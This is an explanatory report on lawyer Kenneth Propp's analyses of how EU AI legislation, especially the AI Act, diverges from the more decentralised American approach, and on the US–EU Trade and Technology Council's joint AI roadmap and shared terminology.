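# Kenneth Propp on US–EU divergence in AI governance and the Trade and Technology Council

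## Who Kenneth Propp is and the legal tools he compares

Kenneth Propp is an American lawyer who writes about European Union digital law. Since 2020 he has followed the EU's effort to regulate artificial intelligence by statute and compared it with the looser American approach, in which federal agencies, presidents and companies set most of the rules. He published nearly all of this work in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, or with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2021 the US and the EU created the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum where US cabinet members and European Commission leaders met to coordinate policy.

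### From government lawyer to commentator

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Ken Propp joins CBDF as Senior Fellow*, Propp was a senior lawyer at the State Department, where he negotiated agreements with the EU on legal assistance, airline passenger records and financial transaction data. From 2011 to 2015 he was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU in Brussels. There he led the mission's work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and on the talks over Privacy Shield, a scheme under which American companies could receive personal data from Europe by certifying that they met European privacy requirements. He had earlier been legal adviser to the US embassy in Germany, according to the Atlantic Council's staff biography, *Kenneth Propp*.

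From 2016 to 2018 he was director of trade policy at BSA, an association of major software companies. He is now a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center and at the Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes on access to data across national borders. He also teaches EU law at Georgetown University.

Lawfare's contributor note, *Kenneth Propp*, says that he "also advises companies on transatlantic digital policy", and the Atlantic Council says that he "advises and advocates" on data trade, privacy and security. Neither names the companies. Readers may want to keep this work in mind, since many of the European rules he assesses apply to American technology firms.

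### What he has written on AI

Two co-authors recur: Mark MacCarthy, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who also teaches at Georgetown, and Frances Burwell, a colleague at the Europe Center. In order of date, the writings that touch on AI are these:

- March 2020, with MacCarthy. MacCarthy and Propp (2020), in *The EU's White Paper on AI*, assessed the consultation paper in which the Commission first outlined an AI law.
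- April 2021, with MacCarthy. MacCarthy and Propp (2021), in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, went through the draft AI Act a week after its release.
- June 2023, signed answers in a group piece. In the Atlantic Council's *The world's regulatory superpower is taking on a regulatory nightmare* (2023), Propp, Burwell and Steven Tiell each responded separately to questions about the European Parliament's version of the Act.
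- December 2023, a signed contribution to a group piece. Burwell, Brookie and colleagues, in *Experts react*, commented on the political deal over the Act; Propp's part deals only with its use by police.
- December 2025, with MacCarthy. MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, examined the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws.
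- January 2026, with Burwell. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, traced Europe's wish to depend less on foreign technology, with AI as one topic among many.
- June 2026, alone. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, explained a proposal that, in spite of its name, matters to him mainly for its rules on which cloud companies may host sensitive government data.

This is a small body of work on AI, and only the first two articles are entirely about its regulation. The 2023 contributions are a few paragraphs each, and much of the December 2025 article is about privacy law and industrial policy.

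Most of Propp's publications are about data, particularly who may send it across the Atlantic and which governments may demand to see it. When he joined the Cross-Border Data Forum in 2021, its announcement listed seven of his recent publications, all on cross-border data. The Forum's *Posts by Kenneth Propp* lists a June 2024 article on American limits on sending personal data to countries such as Russia and China, and the Forum carried another in February 2025 on European privacy enforcement. He seems to have published no article mainly about AI rules in 2022 or 2024. His 2022 report with Burwell, the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty in practice*, covered digital policy as a whole. This gap makes it harder to find his view of the TTC, because the TTC's Joint AI Roadmap, its plan for shared AI terms and cooperation on standards, dates from December 2022.

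Outsiders also can't tell which sentences of a joint article are Propp's. But in his June 2023 piece he quoted the 2021 article in the first person ("As I wrote for Lawfare") and said that his earlier assessment "remains generally true". He therefore holds at least its central judgment as his own, namely that the draft was a graduated scheme rather than a heavy-handed ban on technology. The 2021 article's complaint that Big Tech came out of the draft "virtually unscathed" is also relevant to the matter of his clients, because it is an unlikely talking point for industry.

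### The European instruments

A *regulation* is a law that applies directly in all twenty-seven EU member states. A directive, the EU's other main kind of law, takes effect through legislation that each country writes for itself. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each work out a position. The three institutions then negotiate a common text behind closed doors, in talks known as a trilogue. Propp explained this sequence to American readers in June 2023, the day after Parliament voted on the AI Act. He pointed out that passage by Congress is typically the decisive step in Washington, whereas Parliament's vote only allowed negotiations with the member states to begin, and a bill can still change substantially in those negotiations.

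A regulation can bind companies and public authorities, including some outside Europe. The draft AI Act covered providers anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, as well as foreign providers and users if people in the EU used a system's output. MacCarthy and Propp called this an "effects" test.

Repealing a regulation is slow because the EU has to pass another law by the same route, unless the Court of Justice annuls the first one. An omnibus, as MacCarthy and Propp explain, speeds up changes by amending several laws in one bill, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. The Commission can make some smaller changes itself through delegated acts, a simpler procedure with limits set by the law. Under the 2021 draft, for example, it could update the list of high-risk uses.

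Propp is concerned most with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its design to Europe's product safety law, which explains why so much of it deals with checks before sale. The Act sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers, which City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* (2024), a hostile commentary, lists as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. It bans unacceptable uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Limited-risk systems must meet disclosure rules, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and minimal-risk systems face almost no new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes and underlie chatbots. Their developers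 must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission proposed the Act on April 21, 2021, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text on March 13, 2024, the Council approved it in May, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, most high-risk duties from August 2026, and the duties for high-risk AI inside already regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027.

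In their December 2025 article, MacCarthy and Propp count "general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots" among the high-risk applications, which could mislead readers. Under the Act, general-purpose models are subject to their own obligations whatever their use, and a chatbot becomes a high-risk system only when its intended use falls within the high-risk category, such as when an employer uses it to rank job applicants.

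The Act's requirements are broad, and companies need more exact specifications to build to. A *technical standard* is a document that sets out in detail how to do or measure something, such as testing a system's accuracy. In Europe, the Commission asks private standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that match a law. These are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, the product of a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance itself. The standards body can revise or withdraw the standard, and the Commission can remove it from the list. American standards are usually voluntary too. The best known for AI is the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal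 agency, published in January 2023.

Under this arrangement, delays in writing standards can delay the law. In 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. According to MacCarthy and Propp, it said that it and a technical committee needed more time to prepare standards and guidance.

A *conformity assessment* is a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. MacCarthy and Propp focused on who should carry it out. The Commission's 2020 White Paper would have given the job to "notified bodies", independent testing organisations that member states designate. The Commission largely abandoned this approach in its 2021 draft, which let makers of stand-alone high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, with an outside body required only for facial identification. AI that served as a safety component in a consumer product would go through the third-party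 check that product law already required. The final Act mostly kept this division, though makers of biometric systems can also do their own assessment if they apply the harmonised standards in full.

The provider must carry out the assessment, and whoever substantially modifies the system must repeat it. It results in a mark on the product and a declaration that regulators can ask to see. MacCarthy and Propp criticised the 2021 version, writing that it "is a procedure, not a document" and left no audit report for the public or the regulator to read. National authorities can in effect overrule a favourable assessment by ordering a company to fix a system or take it off the market. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal*, a think-tank commentary on the December 2023 agreement, puts the top fine, for breaking the Act's bans, at 7 percent of a company's global turnover.

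### The American instruments

An *executive order* is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It does not normally bind companies directly, but it affects them when an agency acts on it using powers that Congress has already granted. For example, President Biden's order on AI of October 30, 2023 used an existing defence production law to require reports from developers of the largest models. Courts can block an order that exceeds the president's authority, and Congress can override one by statute. The most common threat to an order is that the next president can revoke it with a signature, as President Trump did with Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

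That short life is worth remembering when people set the two systems side by side. The German Marshall Fund (2024), a transatlantic think tank, treated the AI Act and the 2023 order as the European and American forms of AI regulation. They did cover much of the same ground, and Burwell wrote in December 2023 that the two shared similar aspirations. She added that Brussels "has created real rules", with fines behind them. (The comparison is hers; Propp's contribution to the same piece does not discuss the order.)

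Much American policy is even less formal. The White House can send agencies guidance on how to use their existing powers. In 2020, MacCarthy and Propp compared the White Paper with a draft of such guidance from the Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office, addressed to agencies that each regulate one sector. To bind companies, an agency must then write its own rule under a statute that authorizes it, and a later administration must follow a formal procedure to repeal that rule.

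A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to a government. In July 2023, for example, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their models tested for dangers before release. Such a promise covers only the companies that make it and creates no new legal duty by itself, though the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might treat a broken promise as consumer deception under existing law. A company can withdraw, and the harm is mostly to its reputation.

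### An instrument for joining the two

In a *mutual recognition* agreement, each side accepts the other's product checks as valid in its own market. Governments negotiate the agreement, it binds their regulators, and either side can normally end it by giving notice. The EU and the United States have had one since 1998 for goods such as telecommunications equipment. Their rules remain different, but an American laboratory can test a device against the European requirements and European authorities accept the result, so the manufacturer does not need a second round of testing abroad.

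In 2021, MacCarthy and Propp raised the possibility of extending the idea to AI, crediting a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The draft Act limited the potential benefit, because an agreement like the 1998 one saves money where the law requires outside testing. Under the draft, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would check their own compliance, which a US company could do as well as a European one. The savings would have gone mainly to makers of facial identification systems and of products, such as medical devices, that already needed a third-party check.

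## How Propp contrasts European legislation with the American approach

Propp compares the two systems mostly in two articles he wrote with Mark MacCarthy, in March 2020 and April 2021. Both are mainly about Europe. The 2020 article discusses the United States in a few sentences, and the 2021 article does so in one section near the end.

### The White Paper of 2020

Press coverage of the Commission's February 2020 White Paper focused mostly on its dropping an earlier idea for a three-to-five-year moratorium on facial recognition. MacCarthy and Propp thought the rest of the plan mattered more, and they called it "sensible and thoughtful". They argued that the Commission had moved away from the approach of the GDPR, which covers nearly all handling of personal data, though they expected Americans to see another case of Europe writing rules first. The White Paper would put new duties only on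 AI used in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. A few uses, including hiring and facial recognition, would count as high-risk in any sector.

They also thought the Commission was responding to real failures. A Dutch court had found that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights. A journalist had found racial bias in American recidivism scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a researcher had found it in a health care algorithm that had been running for years. Each problem came to light only after the system was in use, which is the argument for checking such systems beforehand.

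MacCarthy and Propp's main criticism was of the White Paper's scope. The paper defined AI broadly but focused its discussion on machine learning, while many recidivism scores use regression, a much older statistical method. An unfair score harms a defendant just as much when the method is old, so they wanted the rules to cover every high-risk automated decision system, regardless of technique. They pointed to a Canadian government directive and a 2019 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, for usable definitions.

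The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act covered machine learning, rules-based software and traditional statistics. The final Act is somewhat narrower. Article 3(1) requires that a system "infers" from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A hand-written points checklist for parole could therefore fall outside the Act, even if much depends on the score.

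MacCarthy and Propp saw a resemblance to American policy in enforcement. Under the White Paper, existing regulators in finance, aviation, medicines and other fields kept their powers. MacCarthy and Propp took this as encouragement to enforce AI rules sector by sector, an approach similar to that of the White House's draft guidance to American agencies. The resemblance is limited because European authorities would enforce a common set of binding requirements, while the American guidance advised agencies on whether and how to regulate.

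### The draft Act of 2021

Fourteen months later the Commission proposed a bill, which MacCarthy and Propp called "a direct challenge to Silicon Valley's common view" that the law should leave new technology alone. Most of the duties fell on providers, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. Under the "effects" test, the bill would cover an American firm that used AI to screen applicants for a job in Lyon, even if the firm had no office in Europe.

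They were less impressed by the bans, writing that "there may be less here than meets the eye". The ban on manipulative systems would mean little until a regulator decided which systems were manipulative. They thought the ban on social scoring by governments was largely "a matter of optics", a way of declaring that Europe was not China. The ban on live facial recognition by police had wide exceptions.

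The high-risk rules had more substance. Training data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Providers had to document how a system worked and how accurate it was, and design it so that a human overseer could override its output or stop it. They had to keep monitoring it after the sale, and a system that kept learning would need a new conformity assessment if it changed substantially. MacCarthy and Propp noted that American financial regulators already expected banks to govern their models in a similar way, so the idea was less foreign to the United States than it looked. The final Act relaxed the demand for error-free data, which Article 10(3) requires only "to the best extent possible".

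They called the enforcement scheme "particularly baroque". National authorities would investigate, demand source code if necessary and order systems off the market, but another member state or the Commission could object and trigger an EU-wide review. The Commission would also chair a new AI Board, giving it a bigger role than it has in data protection. In the final Act, a member state's representative chairs the Board (Article 65), while the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (Article 88).

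The draft's top fine, for banned uses and for breaking the data rules, was €30 million or 6 percent of global turnover, whichever was higher. Article 99 of the final Act raised the maximum for banned uses but lowered it for breaking the data rules to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for most companies.

### Four gaps in the draft

MacCarthy and Propp listed several "surprising" omissions. The table compares them with the Act as it became law in 2024, using the official text from the Council of the EU. An amending regulation, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since changed parts of the Act.

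| Missing from the 2021 draft | In the 2024 Act | Gap closed? |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias assessments.** No clear duty to test for worse outcomes among protected groups, or to publish the results | Article 10(2)(f)–(g): providers must examine their data for bias and act on what they find. Article 27: some users must assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Partly. No general duty to publish results by race or sex |
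| **Notice to affected people.** No duty to tell people that an algorithm had sorted them for benefits, credit, education or jobs | Article 26(11): users of listed high-risk systems must tell the people whom the decisions concern. Article 86: a right to an explanation of decisions with significant effects | Largely |
| **Large platforms.** Algorithms for social media, search, online shopping and app stores not high-risk | Annex III still leaves these uses off the high-risk list. Articles 53 and 55 put duties on developers of general-purpose models, including some of the same companies | Mostly not |
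| **Public access to assessments.** No audit report, and companies could keep even the declaration of conformity from the public | Article 43 keeps internal checks for most listed systems. Articles 49 and 71 and Annex VIII: most providers must file the declaration in a public database | Partly. The assessment itself stays private |

The Article 27 assessment comes closest to what they wanted on bias. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, it applies when public authorities use high-risk systems and when anyone uses them to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. It doesn't normally apply to employers using hiring tools.

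In signed answers for the Atlantic Council in June 2023, Propp called Parliament's version of this assessment "murky" and counted it among the "onerous requirements" that Parliament had added. This is slightly at odds with the complaint in the 2021 article, but the two can be reconciled. The article called for a comparison of outcomes between protected groups, which is narrower and easier to measure than the general human rights review Parliament wanted. Propp did not explain the difference himself.

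MacCarthy and Propp seem to have missed Article 60 of the 2021 proposal, which already set up a public database where providers had to file documents including the declaration of conformity. Their larger point about public access still holds, because in the declaration a company states only that it believes it has complied, without explaining how it reached that view. The Act also keeps entries on police, migration and border systems in a section closed to the public.

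They attributed the lenience toward platforms to the Commission having already aimed two other bills, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, at the large American platforms. Parliament later tried to add the recommendation systems of large social networks to the high-risk list, but Burwell noted in December 2023 that the final deal did not include them.

### Police use of facial recognition

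The 2021 draft let police use live facial recognition in public places to look for crime victims, prevent a specific terrorist threat and find suspects in serious crimes. MacCarthy and Propp expected this to disappoint civil liberties groups and satisfy national governments. Two years later Parliament voted to remove the exceptions. Propp, writing alone in June 2023, doubted that this change would last. He wrote that police forces were "sure to push back" and that the final version "could well be more accommodating of member states' security interests".

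In his contribution to the December 2023 reactions by Burwell and colleagues, Propp wrote that negotiators settled two issues last: police use of AI and foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. Many in Parliament feared mass surveillance, while the member states wanted police to be able to use the technology at volatile public events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. Propp called the outcome "a classic EU legislative compromise" and added that the list of permitted uses "appears to be quite close to the exceptions that the Commission had proposed".

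The text was not yet public when he wrote that, but it mostly supports his account. Article 5(1)(h) keeps the same three purposes but narrows the list of crimes from the draft's 32 offences, taken from the European arrest warrant, to the 16 in Annex II. Police still need approval from a court or an independent authority, and each member state decides whether to allow the practice at all. Konstantinos Komaitis, who contributed to the same piece, was more worried than Propp and warned that the exemptions for police and national security left room for abuse.

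In 2021, MacCarthy and Propp also pointed out that the ban did not cover searches of recorded footage, like those the FBI ran after the Capitol riot. The final Act still permits these searches. Article 26(10) requires authorisation for them within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a suspect from facts linked to the offence, which is roughly what the FBI was doing.

Propp saw "no realistic prospect of federal action" on police facial recognition in the United States, where only a few local governments had restricted it. He still thought the European compromise was "bound to have an impact" on the American debate, as the GDPR had. This is a modest prediction, since Congress had still not passed a general privacy law more than five years after the GDPR came into force.

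### Why they expected the systems to stay apart

In 2021 MacCarthy and Propp wrote flatly that the United States would not copy the EU's structure of common rules, checks before sale and monitoring afterwards. Their reasoning went like this:

1. The Obama administration left AI to existing agencies, and the Trump administration extended that policy, with instructions not to overregulate.
2. The Biden administration would probably keep the decentralised approach, perhaps with more attention to risk.
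3. The two sides have different regulatory philosophies, and business, consumer and civil society groups have different weight in each. This would "sharply limit" any agreement, though it left room for cooperation on narrower matters.

The account of the Trump years is accurate, but the agencies left to deal with AI often did little. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, examined their response in Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (2023). A 2019 executive order told agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. The White House issued the guidance for these plans 15 months late, and by December 2022, according to a Stanford report Engler cites, only five of 41 major agencies had produced one. Engler thought only the health department's plan was thorough.

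For its first two years the Biden administration did roughly what MacCarthy and Propp had predicted. Its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, set out principles for agencies to apply sector by sector and bound no one. Propp was losing patience with this style of government by then. In their Atlantic Council report of the same month, he and Frances Burwell complained that US digital policy "largely consists of disparate initiatives", with responsibility scattered across the White House and at least five agencies. They thought Washington would have little luck talking Brussels out of rules it disliked until it had a clearer policy of its own. (Google and Amazon Web Services were among the sponsors of the work. The Atlantic Council says that its partners are not responsible for the content.)

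The prediction fits 2023 less well. In July, the White House secured voluntary commitments directly from companies instead of working through sector regulators. Fifteen companies eventually signed, according to the Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*. In *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*, Pouget (2023) called these promises "cold comfort to Europeans" and saw the October executive order as a move toward enforceable requirements. He added that the order was not an American AI Act because it was not legislation.

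Much of the order was still decentralised, and it set agencies to work on AI in their own fields. In *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI* (Brookie, Whitman and colleagues, 2023), Rose Jackson called it a major step for "a sectoral approach". But the reporting duty for the largest models applied across sectors, to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Article 51 of the AI Act sets a similar threshold at 10²⁵. The US and EU therefore came closest on general-purpose models, which neither the Act's 2021 draft nor MacCarthy and Propp's article on it had covered. The similarity ended with the order, which lasted less than 15 months.

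State and local laws are a bigger problem for the 2021 prediction. MacCarthy and Propp mentioned them only in connection with facial recognition. In 2023 New York City began to enforce a law that requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. These requirements are close to the protections that MacCarthy and Propp had found lacking in the European draft. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, though legislators postponed it before it took effect. RANE's *Reviewing Biden's AI Executive Order and How It Compares to EU Legislation* (2023) had suggested that a patchwork of federal rules might lead some states to look to the EU for guidance. California's governor, however, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive models, and ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think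 tank, contrasted that defeat with the EU's success in passing legislation. None of these laws requires a European-style conformity assessment, so the prediction remains literally correct. Still, American legislators adopted more of the European agenda, whether by borrowing it or arriving at it independently, than MacCarthy and Propp had led readers to expect.

The claim about philosophies and interest groups is the hardest to assess because it comes without evidence. Events in late 2023 don't fit it very well. France, Germany and Italy lobbied against obligations for foundation models to protect their own start-ups. Pouget reports that Europeans suspected the dominant American companies of backing stricter rules to keep competitors out. On regulating foundation models, at least, a group's commercial position explains its stance better than whether it was European or American.

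Propp seems to have published nothing on the voluntary commitments, the executive order or the state AI laws. In June 2023, he wrote that Congress was "slowly moving in the same direction" as countries drafting AI laws, and that a forthcoming bill from Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was likely to be influential. Schumer's effort produced a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no comprehensive law, so the more pessimistic 2021 article proved more accurate.

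### Engler's comparison, use by use

Engler reached a similar conclusion through a more detailed comparison. He found "near perfect overlap" between the principles in the AI Bill of Rights, the federal Risk Management Framework and the draft AI Act, which all call for qualities such as accuracy, safety, non-discrimination and transparency. But he found little agreement in what each government was doing about eight kinds of AI application. For chatbots, social media feeds, online shopping algorithms and generative models, he listed European laws or drafts but no American policy.

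He expected the least trouble with physical products such as medical devices. American manufacturers already build to stricter European safety rules in order to sell there, and he thought they would do the same for AI components. He expected more trouble with systems used for decisions about jobs, credit and education, to which US agencies can apply existing law only piecemeal. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can require a lender to explain why its software refused a loan, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against discriminatory hiring tools. Engler found no sector in which an agency had the authority to enforce all the principles the White House had endorsed. He also cautioned against exaggerating the harm, because companies already adapt many of these systems to one country and language, so conflicting rules cost them less than they would for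 a product sold unchanged everywhere.

Some commentators think the contrast is overdone. CEPA's *The Quiet US Revolution in AI Regulation* argued, while the AI Act was still a bill, that the United States was in many ways moving faster than Europe. At a conference summarised in Gundani-Charumbira's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026), Joseph Dunne and Andreas Jungherr disputed the story that Europe regulates while America innovates. Engler's comparison helps show the limits of such objections. American agencies were busy, but much of what they produced was guidance, and it was unclear how far they could enforce it.

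Engler differs most from MacCarthy and Propp on the cause of the divergence. In their 2021 article, MacCarthy and Propp attributed it to philosophy and interests, which change slowly if at all. Engler attributed much of it to a lack of legal powers, which Congress could supply by statute without Americans coming to think like Europeans. Congress passed no such statute while Biden was in office. Engler also wanted the EU to let its regulators adapt the high-risk rules to each sector, which would have brought the Act closer to American practice and to the sector-by-sector scheme that MacCarthy and Propp had liked in the White Paper.

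## What the Trade and Technology Council did on AI, and what Propp had proposed

In April 2021 the TTC was still a proposal. The European Commission had offered it to the incoming Biden administration in a blueprint for transatlantic cooperation, along with "work on an AI agreement", for which it gave no details. MacCarthy and Propp thought both governments would find cooperation on AI politically attractive, and they ended their article on the draft AI Act with brief, tentative suggestions for how to pursue it.

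### The 2021 suggestions

The boldest proposal was self-certification modeled on the Privacy Shield data-transfer scheme. Under Privacy Shield, an American company certified every year to the Commerce Department that it followed principles agreed between the European Commission and the US government, and it published a promise to keep following them. If it broke the promise, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception. MacCarthy and Propp suggested that, once the EU had settled its criteria for high-risk AI systems, US companies could similarly certify that they met them, "subject to U.S. government control".

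Privacy Shield was a slightly awkward model. It rested on the Commission's power to declare another country's data protection adequate. The AI Act gives the Commission no such power, so the EU would have had to change the law or conclude an international agreement. Washington would have needed an agency that could judge whether a credit-scoring model met European requirements on accuracy and human oversight, which is harder than checking a privacy policy. A smaller problem was that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. That objection has little to do with credit scoring or hiring software, and the scheme that replaced Privacy Shield in 2023 also relies on self-certification.

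Mutual recognition of conformity assessments had a firmer legal basis. Article 39 of the draft, kept in the final Act, allows testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to carry out the same assessments as European ones. The US and the EU would have to negotiate the agreement, choose the bodies and trust each other's supervision of them. The US would also need its own AI requirements for European bodies to test against, and it had hardly any at the federal level outside a few fields such as medical devices.

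Joint research required money and staff but no new regulation. MacCarthy and Propp had in mind partnerships between governments and companies under the existing US–EU Science and Technology Agreement, similar to an arrangement the United States had recently made with Britain. Talks between specialised regulators would have needed even fewer resources. American agencies responsible for finance, consumer protection or employment would compare their approaches with those of their European counterparts, and the two sides might eventually accept each other's checks in a particular field.

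### How the TTC worked

The two sides founded the TTC at their summit in June 2021. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired it for the United States, and Commission Executive Vice Presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis chaired it for the EU. The council met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. Ten working groups of officials did the detailed work between meetings, and the first group, on technology standards, was mainly responsible for AI.

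All five chairs came from the executive side of government, and neither Congress nor the European Parliament had to vote on what they agreed. According to a cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), the Commission asked member states to endorse the text under a procedure for "non-binding instruments". The TTC therefore had no power over legislators, and it avoided appearing to seek any. According to Burwell and Propp's October 2022 Atlantic Council report, the statements from the first two meetings preserved each side's freedom to regulate, and the formal agenda avoided bills still under debate. Officials repeated the point when they presented their AI plans to outsiders. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) records them as "retaining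 full autonomy" and adds that the "TTC will not produce standards".

### From Pittsburgh to the Joint AI Roadmap

At the first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, the chairs endorsed trustworthy AI, criticised social scoring by authoritarian governments and ordered a study of AI's effect on jobs. SWP, a German research institute, saw a shared commitment to "democratic technology" at that meeting but also diverging ideas about regulating digital markets. At the second meeting, at Paris-Saclay in May 2022, the council created a channel for sharing information about international standards and promised to write a roadmap on AI.

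The Joint AI Roadmap followed at the third meeting, which took place outside Washington on December 5, 2022, according to USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), the official record from the US Trade Representative's office. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is frank about what divides the two sides. They may differ on who should assess risks, on whether the law should require a company to have a risk management system, and on how much to leave to voluntary measures. The roadmap doesn't try to settle any of this. It turns to technical work that both could use whatever their laws required, and assigns it to three expert groups:

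- **Terminology.** The experts would compare how key European, American and international documents use words such as "risk", then work toward shared definitions.
- **Standards and tools.** They would survey international AI standards, pick some for cooperation, and later build a public collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness. The first topics were trustworthiness, bias and risk management.
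- **Monitoring of risks.** They would track existing and emerging risks, using evidence from actual incidents, and develop tests that both sides could use.

The goals are either "short-term" or "long-term", with no dates. In the most ambitious passage, both governments aim to use international standards as the basis for technical regulations and conformity assessments. If they had done so consistently for AI, companies could have built to one specification for both markets. But the commitment applies only "as appropriate" and without prejudice to either legal system, which left each side free to diverge.

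### The shared vocabulary

The terminology group finished first and presented its list at the fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on May 31, 2023. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* defines 65 terms. For most of them, it gives a European definition, an American one and an agreed one, with sources.

The experts borrowed existing definitions where they could. "Profiling" has the GDPR's wording in all three columns and means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their performance at work. The definition of "safety", that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, comes from an international technical specification. "Resilience" comes from a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and "chatbot" from the Oxford English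 Dictionary. For "trustworthy AI", the experts simply joined the three components proposed by the EU's expert group (lawful, ethical and robust) to NIST's longer list of characteristics, which includes security, privacy and explainability.

An annex lists another 41 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "provider", "user" and "conformity", that the experts set aside because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. This was a sensible way to stay out of the AI Act negotiations, but it meant that the vocabulary didn't define "risk", even though it was written for risk-based regulation.

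The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* came out in April 2024. According to the document, the experts added 13 terms and amended 24 after a consultation that drew 34 contributions. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus, though with so few contributions it could also reflect a lack of interest.

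Four of the new entries came from the earlier list of postponed terms. The definition of "AI system" follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), while those of "training data" and "deep fake" draw on the AI Act. The definition of an AI system's life cycle relies on a forthcoming OECD text. The terms "risk", "harm", "provider" and "conformity" still had no agreed meaning.

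The experts also changed the definition of "bias". The first edition's entry on AI bias covered errors that create unfair outcomes. The second edition defines bias as any differential treatment of groups and has a separate entry for bias that does harm. Under the new definition, software that gives dyslexic applicants extra time on a test would be biased, but not harmfully.

### Standards, a code of conduct and the last meeting

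Work on AI standards went more slowly. By the Luleå meeting, the experts had mapped where each side took part in standards projects, to find some of mutual interest. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) lists a charging system for heavy electric vehicles and joint work on plastics recycling and 3D printing as finished results, but no finished AI standard. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI experts, because engineers can see whether a plug fits, while writing a standard for bias requires deciding how much difference between groups of people is acceptable.

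Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had meanwhile become the most urgent subject. In Luleå the two sides added it to their work under the roadmap, and Vestager told reporters that they would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies within weeks. The code was meant to be in place before legislation took effect. The TTC helped start this discussion, but the G7, a group of seven large democracies, was already working on the same problem and published its own code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The TTC endorsed that code at its fifth meeting, in January 2024, according to the European Commission (2024).

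The Council held its sixth and last meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on April 4 and 5, 2024. The new European AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, agreed to a regular dialogue with the US AI Safety Institute, a research and testing body within NIST. They would exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends.

### What it would mean for a hiring tool

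Suppose a company in Denver sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain in Portugal wants to buy it. The AI Act treats the software as a high-risk system, so the company takes on all of a provider's duties. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The Brookings Institution's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* lists "high-risk AI in human services", which includes hiring, among three areas where the Act is most likely to matter worldwide.

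A shared vocabulary would help a little. If the company already follows NIST's framework, it can reuse some of its documentation and expect a Portuguese engineer to understand "traceability" in the same way. But its legal duties depend on the Act's definitions. If the supermarket retrains the software on its own staff records, the two firms need to know whether this counts as a "substantial modification", which could make the supermarket responsible for a new assessment. That term was among the 41 that the TTC postponed.

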